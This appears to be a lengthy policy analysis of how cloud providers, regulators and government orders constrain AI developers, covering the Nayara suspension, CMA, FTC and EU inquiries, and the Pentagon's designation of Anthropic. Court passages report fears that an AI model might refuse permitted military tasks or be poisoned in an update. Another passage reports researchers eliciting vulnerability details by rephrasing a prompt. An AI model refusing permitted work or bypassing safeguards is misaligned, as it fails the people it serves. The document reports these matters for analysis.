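Nayara Energy runs a refinery that accounts for about 8% of India's refining capacity. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of Nayara. On 18 July 2025 the EU included Nayara in new sanctions against Russia, and Microsoft then suspended the services it provided to Nayara, including email. Nayara said that Microsoft had acted on a "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions, according to S&P Global.

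WorldECR (2025) reported that Nayara asked the Delhi High Court for an interim order under India's arbitration law. On Monday 28 July, Justice Purushaindra Kumar Kaurav gave Microsoft formal notice of the case. Rediff's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara* (2025) reports that Microsoft restored the services on Wednesday, just before the hearing.

*Nayara Withdraws Lawsuit as Microsoft Restores Services* (Yadav, 2025) reports that the judge let Nayara withdraw its case and return to court if the problem recurred. He never ruled on whether Microsoft had read the sanctions correctly or broken its contract. Nayara nevertheless announced that the court had disposed of the petition in its favour.

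The timing suggests that the approaching hearing influenced Microsoft, but other explanations are possible. Microsoft said it was talking to the EU about how to keep serving Nayara, according to *Microsoft restores services*, and it may have received an answer that week. It also had reason to avoid a long dispute over a refinery that India relies on. Even without a ruling, a lawsuit can help a tenant by forcing the provider to explain its decision to a judge by a fixed date. Nayara also had an advantage that Parler lacked. Microsoft had cut it off because of sanctions, not because of how it used the software, so restoring its email posed no obvious danger.

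## What competition and digital regulators have found and required

Regulators can open inquiries themselves, whereas a court acts only after a customer sues and sees little beyond the two companies' documents. Regulators can also compel companies to hand over contracts and accounts, and can sometimes impose duties in advance. Those in the UK, the US and the EU have examined the large cloud providers in recent years, concentrating on market shares, partnerships and the difficulty of changing provider. None of these inquiries has yet led to a requirement that providers let an outsider review a suspension.

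### The UK inquiry into switching

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in July 2025 that competition in cloud services was not working well. According to its *Cloud services market investigation* (2025), AWS and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of the 2024 market for basic processing, storage and networking across the UK and the European Economic Area, while Google had 5% to 10%.

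Fewer than 1% of customers change provider in a year, partly because providers charge egress fees for moving data out of their clouds. Each provider's services also work differently, so customers who switch have to rewrite software and retrain staff. AWS and Microsoft had earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% too high, UK customers would overpay by about £500 million a year.

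These figures describe ordinary businesses better than AI developers. The CMA found that only a small number of customers, mainly AI developers, rented the specialised chips used for AI, and that this capacity was no substitute for ordinary cloud services. The CMA's market share figures therefore don't show who controls the large clusters of chips that a frontier developer needs. The switching rate may also be misleading for AI developers, because one that already runs its models on several kinds of chip can probably move work more easily than a retailer can, if another company has enough free machines.

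The CMA also looked at agreements that commit customers to a minimum spend. It concluded that these did not harm competition in their current form, because rival providers could profitably compete against them. This finding is unhelpful to a developer that wants to escape a minimum commitment, although the CMA considered cloud customers generally, not contracts worth over $100 billion.

AWS and Microsoft both rejected the findings, according to ITPro's *‘Misses the mark’: Microsoft, AWS hit out at CMA cloud competition report*. The inquiry group had recommended that the CMA's board consider giving the two companies "strategic market status" in cloud services. Under a 2024 law, the CMA can write binding conduct requirements for a company with this status. It can require the company to trade on fair and reasonable terms, handle users' complaints and disputes effectively, and give notice of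 important changes. It can also forbid discriminatory terms. A suspended AI developer could use all of these requirements, and the one on handling disputes would come close to a right to have the suspension reviewed.

In March 2026 the board accepted voluntary steps on cloud services and decided to investigate Microsoft's business software instead of starting that process, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). AWS and Microsoft agreed to waive egress fees for UK customers over a switching period of at least 180 days, up from 90 and 60 days. They also agreed to charge no more than cost when customers move data between clouds they use side by side, and to write these promises into customers' contracts.

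The companies' lists of actions cover data transfer, technical compatibility and continued talks with the CMA, but not usage policies, suspension or a provider's right to terminate. In *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*, Macfarlanes called the board's choice a surprise and expected it to raise doubts about whether the CMA was using its new powers enough.

In October the CMA reported that both companies had removed transfer fees for departing customers and begun connecting their data centres to those of rivals, starting with Google. It wanted more progress on managing logins across several clouds and on moving software between them. On 19 November it sent out a questionnaire on those two subjects, according to the CMA's *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

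Microsoft welcomed what it called the CMA's acknowledgement that Microsoft's position in cloud "does not justify" designation, as quoted in The Indian Express' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft’s business software grip*. Microsoft's description goes further than the CMA's own announcement, which keeps a full cloud investigation under review. AWS also welcomed the update and pointed to its investment in tools that work across clouds. The next update is due in spring 2027, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*.

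### What US officials saw in the partnership contracts

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began a narrower inquiry than the UK's, which had covered the whole cloud market. The FTC studied three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. It used its power to demand documents for research and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. The five companies supplied contracts and internal papers through September 2024.

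The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) lists publicly reported investments in AI developers of $13.75 billion by Microsoft, $8 billion by Amazon and $2.55 billion by Google. In return, the providers received substantial equity and some rights to share revenue. The developers had to spend a large part of the money on their investor's cloud services.

The FTC's staff also found that providers had rights of consultation, control and exclusivity "to varying degrees". Some providers could influence a developer through consultation or a board seat, and some agreements gave the provider exclusive or preferential treatment. A consultation right can affect usage rules even if it doesn't cover them explicitly, because if a developer has to discuss a new product with its provider before launch, the provider can object then and may never need to invoke its usage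 policy.

The staff had read the contracts, so their report is stronger evidence of these rights than a company's warning to investors. But the staff combined or anonymised confidential details, so readers often can't tell which partnership contains which right. The companies have also renegotiated since the report. For example, Microsoft's exclusivity over OpenAI's products ended in April 2026.

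In its orders, the FTC asked about governance and oversight rights, product releases, the subjects of regular meetings and competition for computing capacity. The published summary of the orders does not mention suspension or usage policies. FTC staff also examined how easily a developer could leave its cloud provider, and warned that exclusivity, spending commitments and technical barriers could make leaving harder.

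They also warned that providers could obtain information unavailable to other companies, including a developer's finances, its customers' usage and how it builds its models. A provider could use this information to improve a competing product or in a dispute with the developer. For example, a provider that knows how many of the developer's customers depend on the provider's machines can estimate how long the developer could survive a suspension.

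The staff made no finding that any company had acted illegally, and their report imposed no duties. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) described the report's significance as uncertain after the change of US administration. The CMA had meanwhile opened and closed merger inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

### The EU's gatekeeper investigation

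The European Commission has gone further towards binding rules. Under the Digital Markets Act, it can designate a company that controls an important gateway between businesses and their customers as a gatekeeper. The company must then follow a list of duties for the service concerned. In November 2025 the Commission opened two investigations into whether to designate AWS and Microsoft Azure, and a third into whether the Act's duties suit cloud services, according to its *Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services* (2025).

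On 25 June 2026, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should be gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. Neither service meets the Act's numerical thresholds, so the Commission relied on other evidence. *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites their size, their investment, the high cost of switching and their long-held positions as the two largest providers in the EU. The Commission also finds that AI tools and partnerships have become decisive when customers choose a cloud, whereas the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found a year earlier that AI played a limited role in that choice.

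Bloomberg reported in early October that the Commission planned to designate both services in November, according to *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026). The final decision was still pending on 30 November, but two people with direct knowledge expected it within weeks, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. They said AWS and Azure would face new conditions on top of the existing duties, but gave no details. The companies would have six months to comply after designation.

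AWS replied that European competition was healthy and that regulations overlapped. It had argued earlier that another EU law, the Data Act, already covers cloud compatibility, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change the way*. Microsoft complained that regulators were ignoring the growth of Google Cloud. Microsoft has a point where AI developers are concerned, because gatekeeper duties for AWS and Azure would leave much of Anthropic's capacity uncovered. Anthropic's largest minimum commitment is to Google, and it also rents from SpaceX.

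### Which EU duties an AI developer could use

Three EU laws are relevant to disputes between a developer and a cloud provider. They protect customers in the EU, so to rely on them, a Californian developer would normally need a European subsidiary that is itself the provider's customer.

| Law | Contesting a usage rule | Contesting a cut-off | Cost of leaving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Digital Markets Act, if AWS and Azure are designated | Little help | A weak argument about termination | Some help |
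| Digital Services Act | Can challenge how the provider applies it | Right to reasons and proportionate treatment | No help |
| Data Act, Article 13 | Possible for some terms the provider imposed | Possible if notice is unreasonably short | Some help |
| Data Act, switching rules | No help | Little help | Main purpose |

### Termination and access under the Digital Markets Act

Article 6(13) of the Digital Markets Act forbids a gatekeeper from setting disproportionate general conditions for terminating its service. Customers must also be able to use those conditions without undue difficulty. Under this wording, a clause letting AWS end a developer's contract immediately over a minor breach is arguably disproportionate.

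The Act's preamble suggests a narrower purpose, which is to stop gatekeepers from making an account harder to close than to open, or from charging customers extra for leaving. A preamble can guide how a court reads the article but can't override it. Even on the wider reading, the ban covers "general" conditions, which may exclude a clause that a developer negotiated individually, and it doesn't mention suspension. The ban is most reliable against a provider that makes it hard for a customer to leave.

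Article 6(12) would help AI developers much more if it covered cloud computing. It requires gatekeepers to offer fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access and an alternative way to settle disputes, but only for app stores, search engines and social networks. Article 12 lets the Commission extend such a duty to other services on the Act's list, including cloud computing, after a market investigation. The third cloud investigation could therefore lead to a duty that gives AI developers some outside review of their access conditions.

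Other gatekeeper duties cover part of the problem. Article 6(5) bars a gatekeeper from favoring its own products in rankings, such as search results. It would probably not stop a provider from giving scarce chips to its own AI products first, because a queue for chips is not a ranking shown to customers. Article 6(2) bars a gatekeeper from using the non-public data that business customers generate on its service to compete with them. That addresses some of the FTC staff's concern about sensitive information, but it may not cover information that a provider received as an investor.

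Article 5(6) of the EU's Digital Markets Act protects a customer's right to report suspected breaches of the law to the authorities, so AWS couldn't use a confidentiality clause to prevent a complaint. The European Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which is a serious deterrent, but it doesn't have to act on complaints. A developer whose cloud service has been cut off would have to persuade the Commission to take up the case or go to a national court.

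### Reasons for a suspension under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act already applies to cloud providers, without any designation. Article 14 requires a provider to publish its restrictions on the information customers supply in clear language and to tell customers about significant changes. The provider must also enforce the restrictions in a "diligent, objective and proportionate manner" and consider the customer's legitimate interests. AWS leaves customers to check its website for changes, which is hard to reconcile with the duty to inform them.

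Article 17 requires a hosting service that suspends an account because the customer's information is illegal or breaks its terms to give the customer a clear and specific statement of reasons by the time the suspension takes effect. The statement must include the facts the provider relied on, the clause it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how the customer can seek redress.

Suppose AWS suspends an AI developer in Dublin after it runs a test attack on its own replica of a bank's network. A proper statement of reasons would show whether AWS knew the target was a replica. If AWS didn't know, the developer could correct the error within hours and would have a written record for a court. If AWS had also shut down an unrelated chatbot, the developer could argue that the response was disproportionate.

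AWS could reply that it acted because of what the program did, and that Articles 14 and 17 concern information. The developer would say that the program is itself information it stored on AWS's machines. The outcome is uncertain, and the developer would have an easier case if AWS had objected to a stored file or to text the model produced. The Act would not help a developer whose provider ended the contract to reclaim its chips.

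The developer would also struggle to get the decision reviewed outside court. Article 20 requires a free internal complaints system that stays open for six months after a decision, and Article 21 lets users take disputes to a certified independent body, whose decisions are not binding. Both apply only to online platforms, which the Act defines as hosting services that spread information to the public at a customer's request. According to the preamble, a cloud service doesn't do this merely by acting as infrastructure for someone else's website or application. If a chatbot is part of an online platform, the Act might therefore give its users more help than it gives its developer.

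The developer could still complain to the national authority that enforces the Act. Article 54 also lets customers seek compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act. That could be valuable where the provider's contract excludes lost revenue, but the developer would have to show that the breach caused the loss. If AWS had good grounds for the suspension and only explained them badly, the compensation might be small.

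### Imposed terms under the Data Act

Under Article 13 of the Data Act, an unfair term that one business imposes on another does not bind the business that had to accept it. A term is always unfair if it excludes liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence, or gives the business that imposed it the exclusive right to interpret the contract. An exclusive right to interpret is close to the problem in many usage disputes, but most standard suspension clauses require the provider to decide "reasonably", so its right to interpret them is not exclusive.

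The Act also presumes a term is unfair if it lets the company that imposed it end the contract at unreasonably short notice without serious grounds. To decide whether the notice is unreasonably short, a court considers whether the customer could switch to a comparable service and how much money it would lose. An AI developer that needs tens of thousands of chips during a shortage could make a good case that the 30 days' notice in AWS's and Google's standard contracts is too short, but a small company that rents a few servers probably could not.

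Before a court considers any of this, the developer has to show that Article 13 covers the term. The article applies to terms on data access and use, or on liability and remedies related to data obligations. A clause on whether a customer can retrieve its stored model weights fits that description, but one on whether the customer may keep running those weights on rented chips is harder to fit because it mainly concerns computing power. A developer could argue that a suspension also cuts off its data, but the provider might answer that it can return the data without restoring access to the machines.

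Article 13 also applies only if the provider imposed the term. A term counts as imposed if the customer tried to negotiate it and couldn't change it, and the provider has the burden of proving that it didn't impose the term. A developer that accepted the standard terms without trying to change them may therefore fail this test. A developer that got a lower price but couldn't change the suspension clause might still qualify, since the test concerns the disputed term. Article 13 covers contracts made after 12 September 2025, and will cover some older long-term contracts from September 2027.

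### Switching under the Data Act

The Data Act's switching rules give customers the right to leave a cloud provider. The provider can require no more than two months' notice and must normally complete the move within 30 days after that. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months. It must keep the service running during the transition and then give the customer at least 30 days to retrieve data. From 12 January 2027, it may not charge for the switch, including egress fees.

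These rules would do little for a developer after a suspension. The contract, presumably including its suspension clause, remains in force during the move. A developer that no longer trusts a cloud's owner could still use the rules to get its data out, preferably before a disagreement leads to a suspension.

Large capacity leases may fall partly or wholly outside the Data Act's rules. The Act defines a data processing service as one that gives customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources that they can quickly take up and release. A provider that leases an entire data centre to one developer for years could argue that the capacity is neither shared nor provided on demand.

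Even if the lease qualifies, Article 31 exempts custom-built services from some of the rules. The exemption applies when the provider built most of a service's main features, or all of its components, for one customer and doesn't also sell the service widely through its catalogue. The provider can then charge for switching and needn't help the customer obtain equivalent performance elsewhere, but the rules on notice and data retrieval still apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed lighter rules for customised services under contracts signed by 12 September 2025, but the proposal excludes basic infrastructure, which is what AI developers mostly rent.

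For the largest developers, the fees that the Act abolishes are a minor part of the cost of leaving a provider. The Act does not count early termination penalties as switching charges, so a provider may still claim them when a customer leaves a fixed-term contract. Anthropic could move its data out of AWS without paying an egress fee and still owe Amazon much of the minimum it has promised to spend.

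## Government orders that reach AI developers through their cloud providers

Competition regulators have mostly tried to make it easier for customers to leave a cloud provider, but other parts of government can override a provider's contract with an AI developer by telling the provider whom it may serve or by restricting what the developer sells. The US government did this three times in 2026. In February the defence secretary ordered military contractors to stop dealing with Anthropic. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and in November it began requiring licences for some chips that serve Chinese companies.

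### The Pentagon's order to its contractors

The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, in March 2025 through other companies' platforms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those companies accepted a special version of Anthropic's usage policy, which allowed offensive cyber operations but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two bans.

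Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the bans, because it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The two sides were arguing about contract wording, although Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label that bars a company from certain defence work, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and wrote that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective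 immediately.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Renting computers to Anthropic and selling Claude through Bedrock are both commercial activities, so Hegseth's statement, read literally, required each of the three companies to stop doing business with either Anthropic or the US military. If all three had chosen the military, Anthropic would have lost much of its computing capacity and about half of its sales at once, even though it hadn't broken any of the providers' own usage rules.

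The statement also seemed to contradict itself. Hegseth required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, but he had just forbidden the contractors that supplied Claude to the Pentagon from doing business with Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), published the same day, told customers that Hegseth had no legal authority for the wider ban. Anthropic argued that a designation could affect only contractors' use of Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban on other business.

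### How the providers read the formal designation

The letter that reached Anthropic on 4 March was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from supplying products or services, as a contractor or subcontractor, for purchases involving national security systems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said it covered customers' use of Claude only as a "direct part of" their military contracts, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026).

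Microsoft's lawyers reached a similar conclusion, and the company said it could continue working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. It kept Claude in its office software, GitHub and Foundry for everyone except the Pentagon. Google and Amazon also kept selling Claude outside defence work, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. The following week, Microsoft asked a federal judge to temporarily block the designation, citing the costs to contractors that build military products on Anthropic's models, as GeekWire reported in *Microsoft’s brief in Anthropic case shows new alliance*.

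The weapons manufacturer Lockheed Martin said it would follow direction from the president and the Pentagon and look for other model suppliers. It expected little disruption because it didn't depend on any single supplier. Microsoft had more to lose from dropping Anthropic, which is its customer, its supplier and a source of sales. An AI developer's best protection against a vague government order may therefore be a cloud provider that earns a lot of money from the developer.

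Hegseth never withdrew the wider ban, and the government's lawyer would not agree to an injunction against it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, pointed out that the Pentagon could enforce the ban without any formal step, by quietly denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. A cloud provider can't easily challenge a decision not to give it a contract, so it might decide that dropping an AI developer is safer. AWS could do this under its standard agreement, which allows termination at a government's request. The developer could sue the government, but it would probably have a weak claim against AWS.

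### The ruling for Anthropic

The Pentagon had based its designation on two statutes, so Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts. In the San Francisco case, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims without a trial.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In an internal memo, the Pentagon cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Officials had praised Claude for two years while the same restrictions applied. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, the Pentagon's negotiator emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin thought this was inconsistent with a real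 fear of sabotage.

She also held that the Fifth Amendment required the government to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting. Nothing showed that the matter was too urgent for that.

A third ground came from the statute, which defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert acts such as hidden malicious code, which are quite different from openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation, then abandoned that argument and said Anthropic might poison a future version. But the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it, and many other software suppliers could also hide something in an update.

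The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards. It never explained which milder measures it had considered. Its rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Michael was judging the other side in his own dispute, much as a cloud provider does when it suspends a rival, but unlike that rival, Anthropic had a legal way to object.

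Lin cancelled the designation under this statute and made her injunction permanent. She also refused the government's request for a short delay, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude and choose another supplier.

### The ruling for the government

The second case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interference with the military during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it ruled 2–1 for the government.

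The main question was whether a company can be a supply chain risk without meaning any harm. The 2018 Act covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. Anthropic argued that the last phrase should be read in light of the others, so "manipulate" implies bad intent. The majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, according to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

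Under this reading, Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). Anthropic had acknowledged that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse a task the Pentagon considered necessary and permitted by the contract. The majority was also concerned about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Military Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

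The majority also disagreed with Lin about the facts, finding that the failed negotiations, rather than Anthropic's public criticism, had caused the designation. It accepted that the approaching war with Iran justified acting quickly, and noted that Anthropic had been able to respond afterwards, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the Act as aimed at hostile actors who use deception, and warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. Her warning could also apply to cloud providers. AWS's standard agreement lets it suspend a customer over a security risk, and a suspension denies the customer use of a system. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer gives the related example of a provider that threatens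 to cut off the government for not paying its bills. The Pentagon could object to a provider's own usage policy on the same grounds it used against Anthropic's.

For now the ruling has limited effect on Anthropic's access to computers. It lets the Pentagon bar Claude from its own systems and from work contractors do for it, but not from the rest of the government. Cloud providers can still rent machines to Anthropic and sell Claude to other customers. Contractors may have to report where they use Anthropic's products in government work and remove them if the Pentagon tells them to. It is less clear whether these requirements cover a contractor's general office work.

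Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant this one because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

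### The June export restrictions

Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone on 12 June in response to a Commerce Department directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The ban didn't require a full shutdown, but a narrower cut-off would have been difficult. AWS knows which company holds an account, but usually not the nationality of each employee who types a prompt. The customer's own users may be even harder to identify.

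For cloud providers, complying meant removing the models from sale and refusing requests to use them. Public accounts describe Anthropic asking AWS to revoke access, but they don't mention a separate order to the cloud providers. AWS had little reason to wait for one, since it would have risked breaking export law by continuing to offer the models. A hospital using Fable 5 through Bedrock lost access even though it hadn't broken Anthropic's policy or AWS's.

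Amazon may also have helped cause the order. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, cites media reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities just by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House, by some accounts after telling Anthropic. Amazon would have had a legitimate reason to report a danger, and as a large shareholder it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. But it also sells competing models, and one analyst told Roytburg that Amazon would often see Anthropic as "the enemy". The reports don't establish which motive mattered more.

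Experts disagreed about the danger. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find the same ones without special prompting. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal in any model that can write secure code. One signer, security company founder Chris Wysopal, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding.

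Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington instead of waiting for a court. The company and the government agreed on safeguards, and the restrictions were lifted a few weeks later, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules*. A lawsuit would have been harder to win than the one over the Pentagon's designation, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on challenging government agencies and one of the laws Lin relied on. Anthropic could still have argued that the order was unconstitutional, but not simply that it was unreasonable.

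### Making cloud providers check their customers

In February and June, the government used existing powers against one developer. Some researchers and legislators want to permanently require cloud providers to check on all large AI developers.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for regulating AI developers through their cloud providers. Governments mostly learn about frontier AI from the developers themselves, who may have reasons to leave things out. Only a few companies can supply the computing that frontier models need, so a regulator that works through those companies has a second source of information and a way to act on it. Governments already work through other businesses in this way, using banks to detect money laundering and airlines to check passengers' identities.

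The proposal gives providers four roles:

| Role | What the provider would do | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securer | Protect models and data on its machines | Stop thieves from copying a model's weights |
| Record keeper | Keep basic records of who uses how much computing | Help investigators trace a model after an incident |
| Verifier | Check customers' identities and some facts about their work | Confirm that a developer reported a very large training run |
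| Enforcer | Limit or refuse service to a customer that breaks the law | Refuse to run a model that lacks a required licence |

The first role mostly protects the developer, which already wants its weights kept safe. The fourth role, enforcer, would affect the developer much more than a private usage policy does, because the provider could say the law left it no choice. Heim and colleagues would also apply the duties to companies that run AI models in their own data centres, so that a developer couldn't avoid those duties by calling its computing internal.

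In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, as banks do under "know your customer" rules, and report when a foreign customer trained a powerful model that could help with cyberattacks. Providers would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses. The proposal would also have let the department restrict or prohibit accounts for particular foreigners or countries.

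In January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule, President Trump revoked one of the orders behind it, President Biden's 2023 order on AI. That removed the basis for the reports on training, but the identity checks also rested on a 2021 order from the end of Trump's first term. Neither requirement would have covered an American developer such as Anthropic renting computers in the United States, so Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers.

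California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024 that would have covered them. Senate Bill 1047 would have applied to the operator of any computing cluster capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which took tens of thousands of the best chips of the time. If a customer used enough computing to train one of the largest models, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, payment details and business purpose
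- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
- log the internet addresses used to reach the machines
- keep these records for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request
- be able to shut down promptly all the resources the customer was using to train or run its models

The last duty required the operator to have an off switch, but the bill didn't specify when the operator must use it. That would have depended on the contract or on other law, so a provider with a broad suspension clause could largely have decided for itself when to use the switch. The bill gave the customer no right to have that decision reviewed.

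Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them. He did not reject checks by cloud providers as such, but Senate Bill 53, the AI safety law he signed a year later, does not require them.

### The remote-access rule

A Chinese laboratory that couldn't import Nvidia's best chips could rent them in a data centre outside China, a gap in export controls that customer checks could help close. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies even if the chips never enter China.

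To tell whether it needs a licence, a provider must know which of its customers are Chinese companies and how much computing they use. It will probably also have to check who is buying through resellers and who owns foreign subsidiaries, since a Chinese laboratory could use either to hide its identity. These are the tasks the 2024 proposal gives to a verifier, limited here to one country. They require the provider to know who the customer is, but not whether the customer's model is dangerous.

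The rule could seriously harm the customers it affects. The Business Times reported that Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If a provider is refused a licence, it can't make an exception in the customer's contract, even if both want to continue.

### Objections to using providers as regulators' agents

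Customers may not want their provider to keep records for the government. Heim and colleagues reply that providers already hold much of the information regulators would need, because they use it for billing. They argue that this information is probably enough to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and roughly how much computing each job used, without exposing the customer's code or data. But it would reveal much less about what the model can do. Once an incident showed that limit, regulators might well ask providers to look inside customers' work, which is what customers feared.

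Foreign governments also worry that the US government may have access to records kept by American companies. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this could make it harder for American providers to sell abroad, and that AI developers might move to countries with weaker rules. They think the scheme needs international agreement to succeed.

Providers may also lack the competence for some of these tasks. Large companies routinely confirm customers' identities, but they don't routinely judge whether a model is too dangerous to run. In June, Amazon's researchers and dozens of security executives apparently reached very different conclusions about the same behaviour in Fable. A regulator could make that judgement itself and ask the provider only factual questions, such as whether a developer has a licence. This would work better if the regulator published its reasons, which the Commerce Department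 had not done when Wysopal complained.

Even when a check is factual, a provider that could be fined heavily for serving a prohibited customer, but not for refusing a permitted one, has good reason to refuse whenever it is unsure. Lockheed Martin's quick decision to look for other model suppliers is consistent with this, although the company may also have wanted to please its largest customer. A law could reduce the problem by protecting providers that make reasonable checks and requiring them to give refused customers reasons and a way to correct mistakes.

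The most serious objection for an AI developer is that these duties would give more power to companies that already compete with it. A provider acting as verifier could learn when a rival starts its next large training run, and one acting as enforcer could delay the run. Heim and colleagues expect only a limited effect on competition, because the duties would cover only the largest providers and customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. That may be true of the cloud market as a whole, but it is less reassuring to frontier developers because they are the customers who spend that much.

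A law requiring cloud providers to maintain shutdown switches, and to use them when officials instruct them to, would give the government more power over AI developers. In February Hegseth tried to isolate Anthropic with a single social media post, and he could threaten much of its computing because a few military contractors supplied it. Anthropic escaped partly because those contractors had commercial reasons to read the order narrowly, and partly because a court blocked it within a month. Had such a law been in force, the contractors would have found it harder to wait for the court's ruling. The law would be safer if it required officials to issue a written order naming the customer and the legal basis, and if it let the developer challenge that order in court before the shutdown, except in a real emergency.

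## How railways and airports divide rule-making between owner and tenant

A freight railway often runs its own locomotives and crews over a competitor's tracks, and an airline lands its own aircraft on a runway that belongs to a city. These are the closest physical precedents for an AI developer that runs its own software on a cloud provider's computers. In each case, the tenant brings its own equipment or software, and the owner sets rules for using the property. Railways and airports have had much longer to work out who may write those rules and who may overrule the owner.

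| | American railways | European railways | American airports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writes the rules | Host railway (the one that controls the track), above a federal safety minimum | Track manager, in a published document | Airport owner, within conditions attached to federal grants |
| Interprets them day to day | Host's dispatchers and managers | Track manager | Airport's managers |
| Enforces them | Host railway; federal regulator for safety | Track manager | Airport owner |
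| Reviews decisions | Federal agency on access; arbitrators or courts on contracts | Independent regulator, then courts | Federal aviation agency, then a federal appeals court |

### Running trains on a rival's tracks

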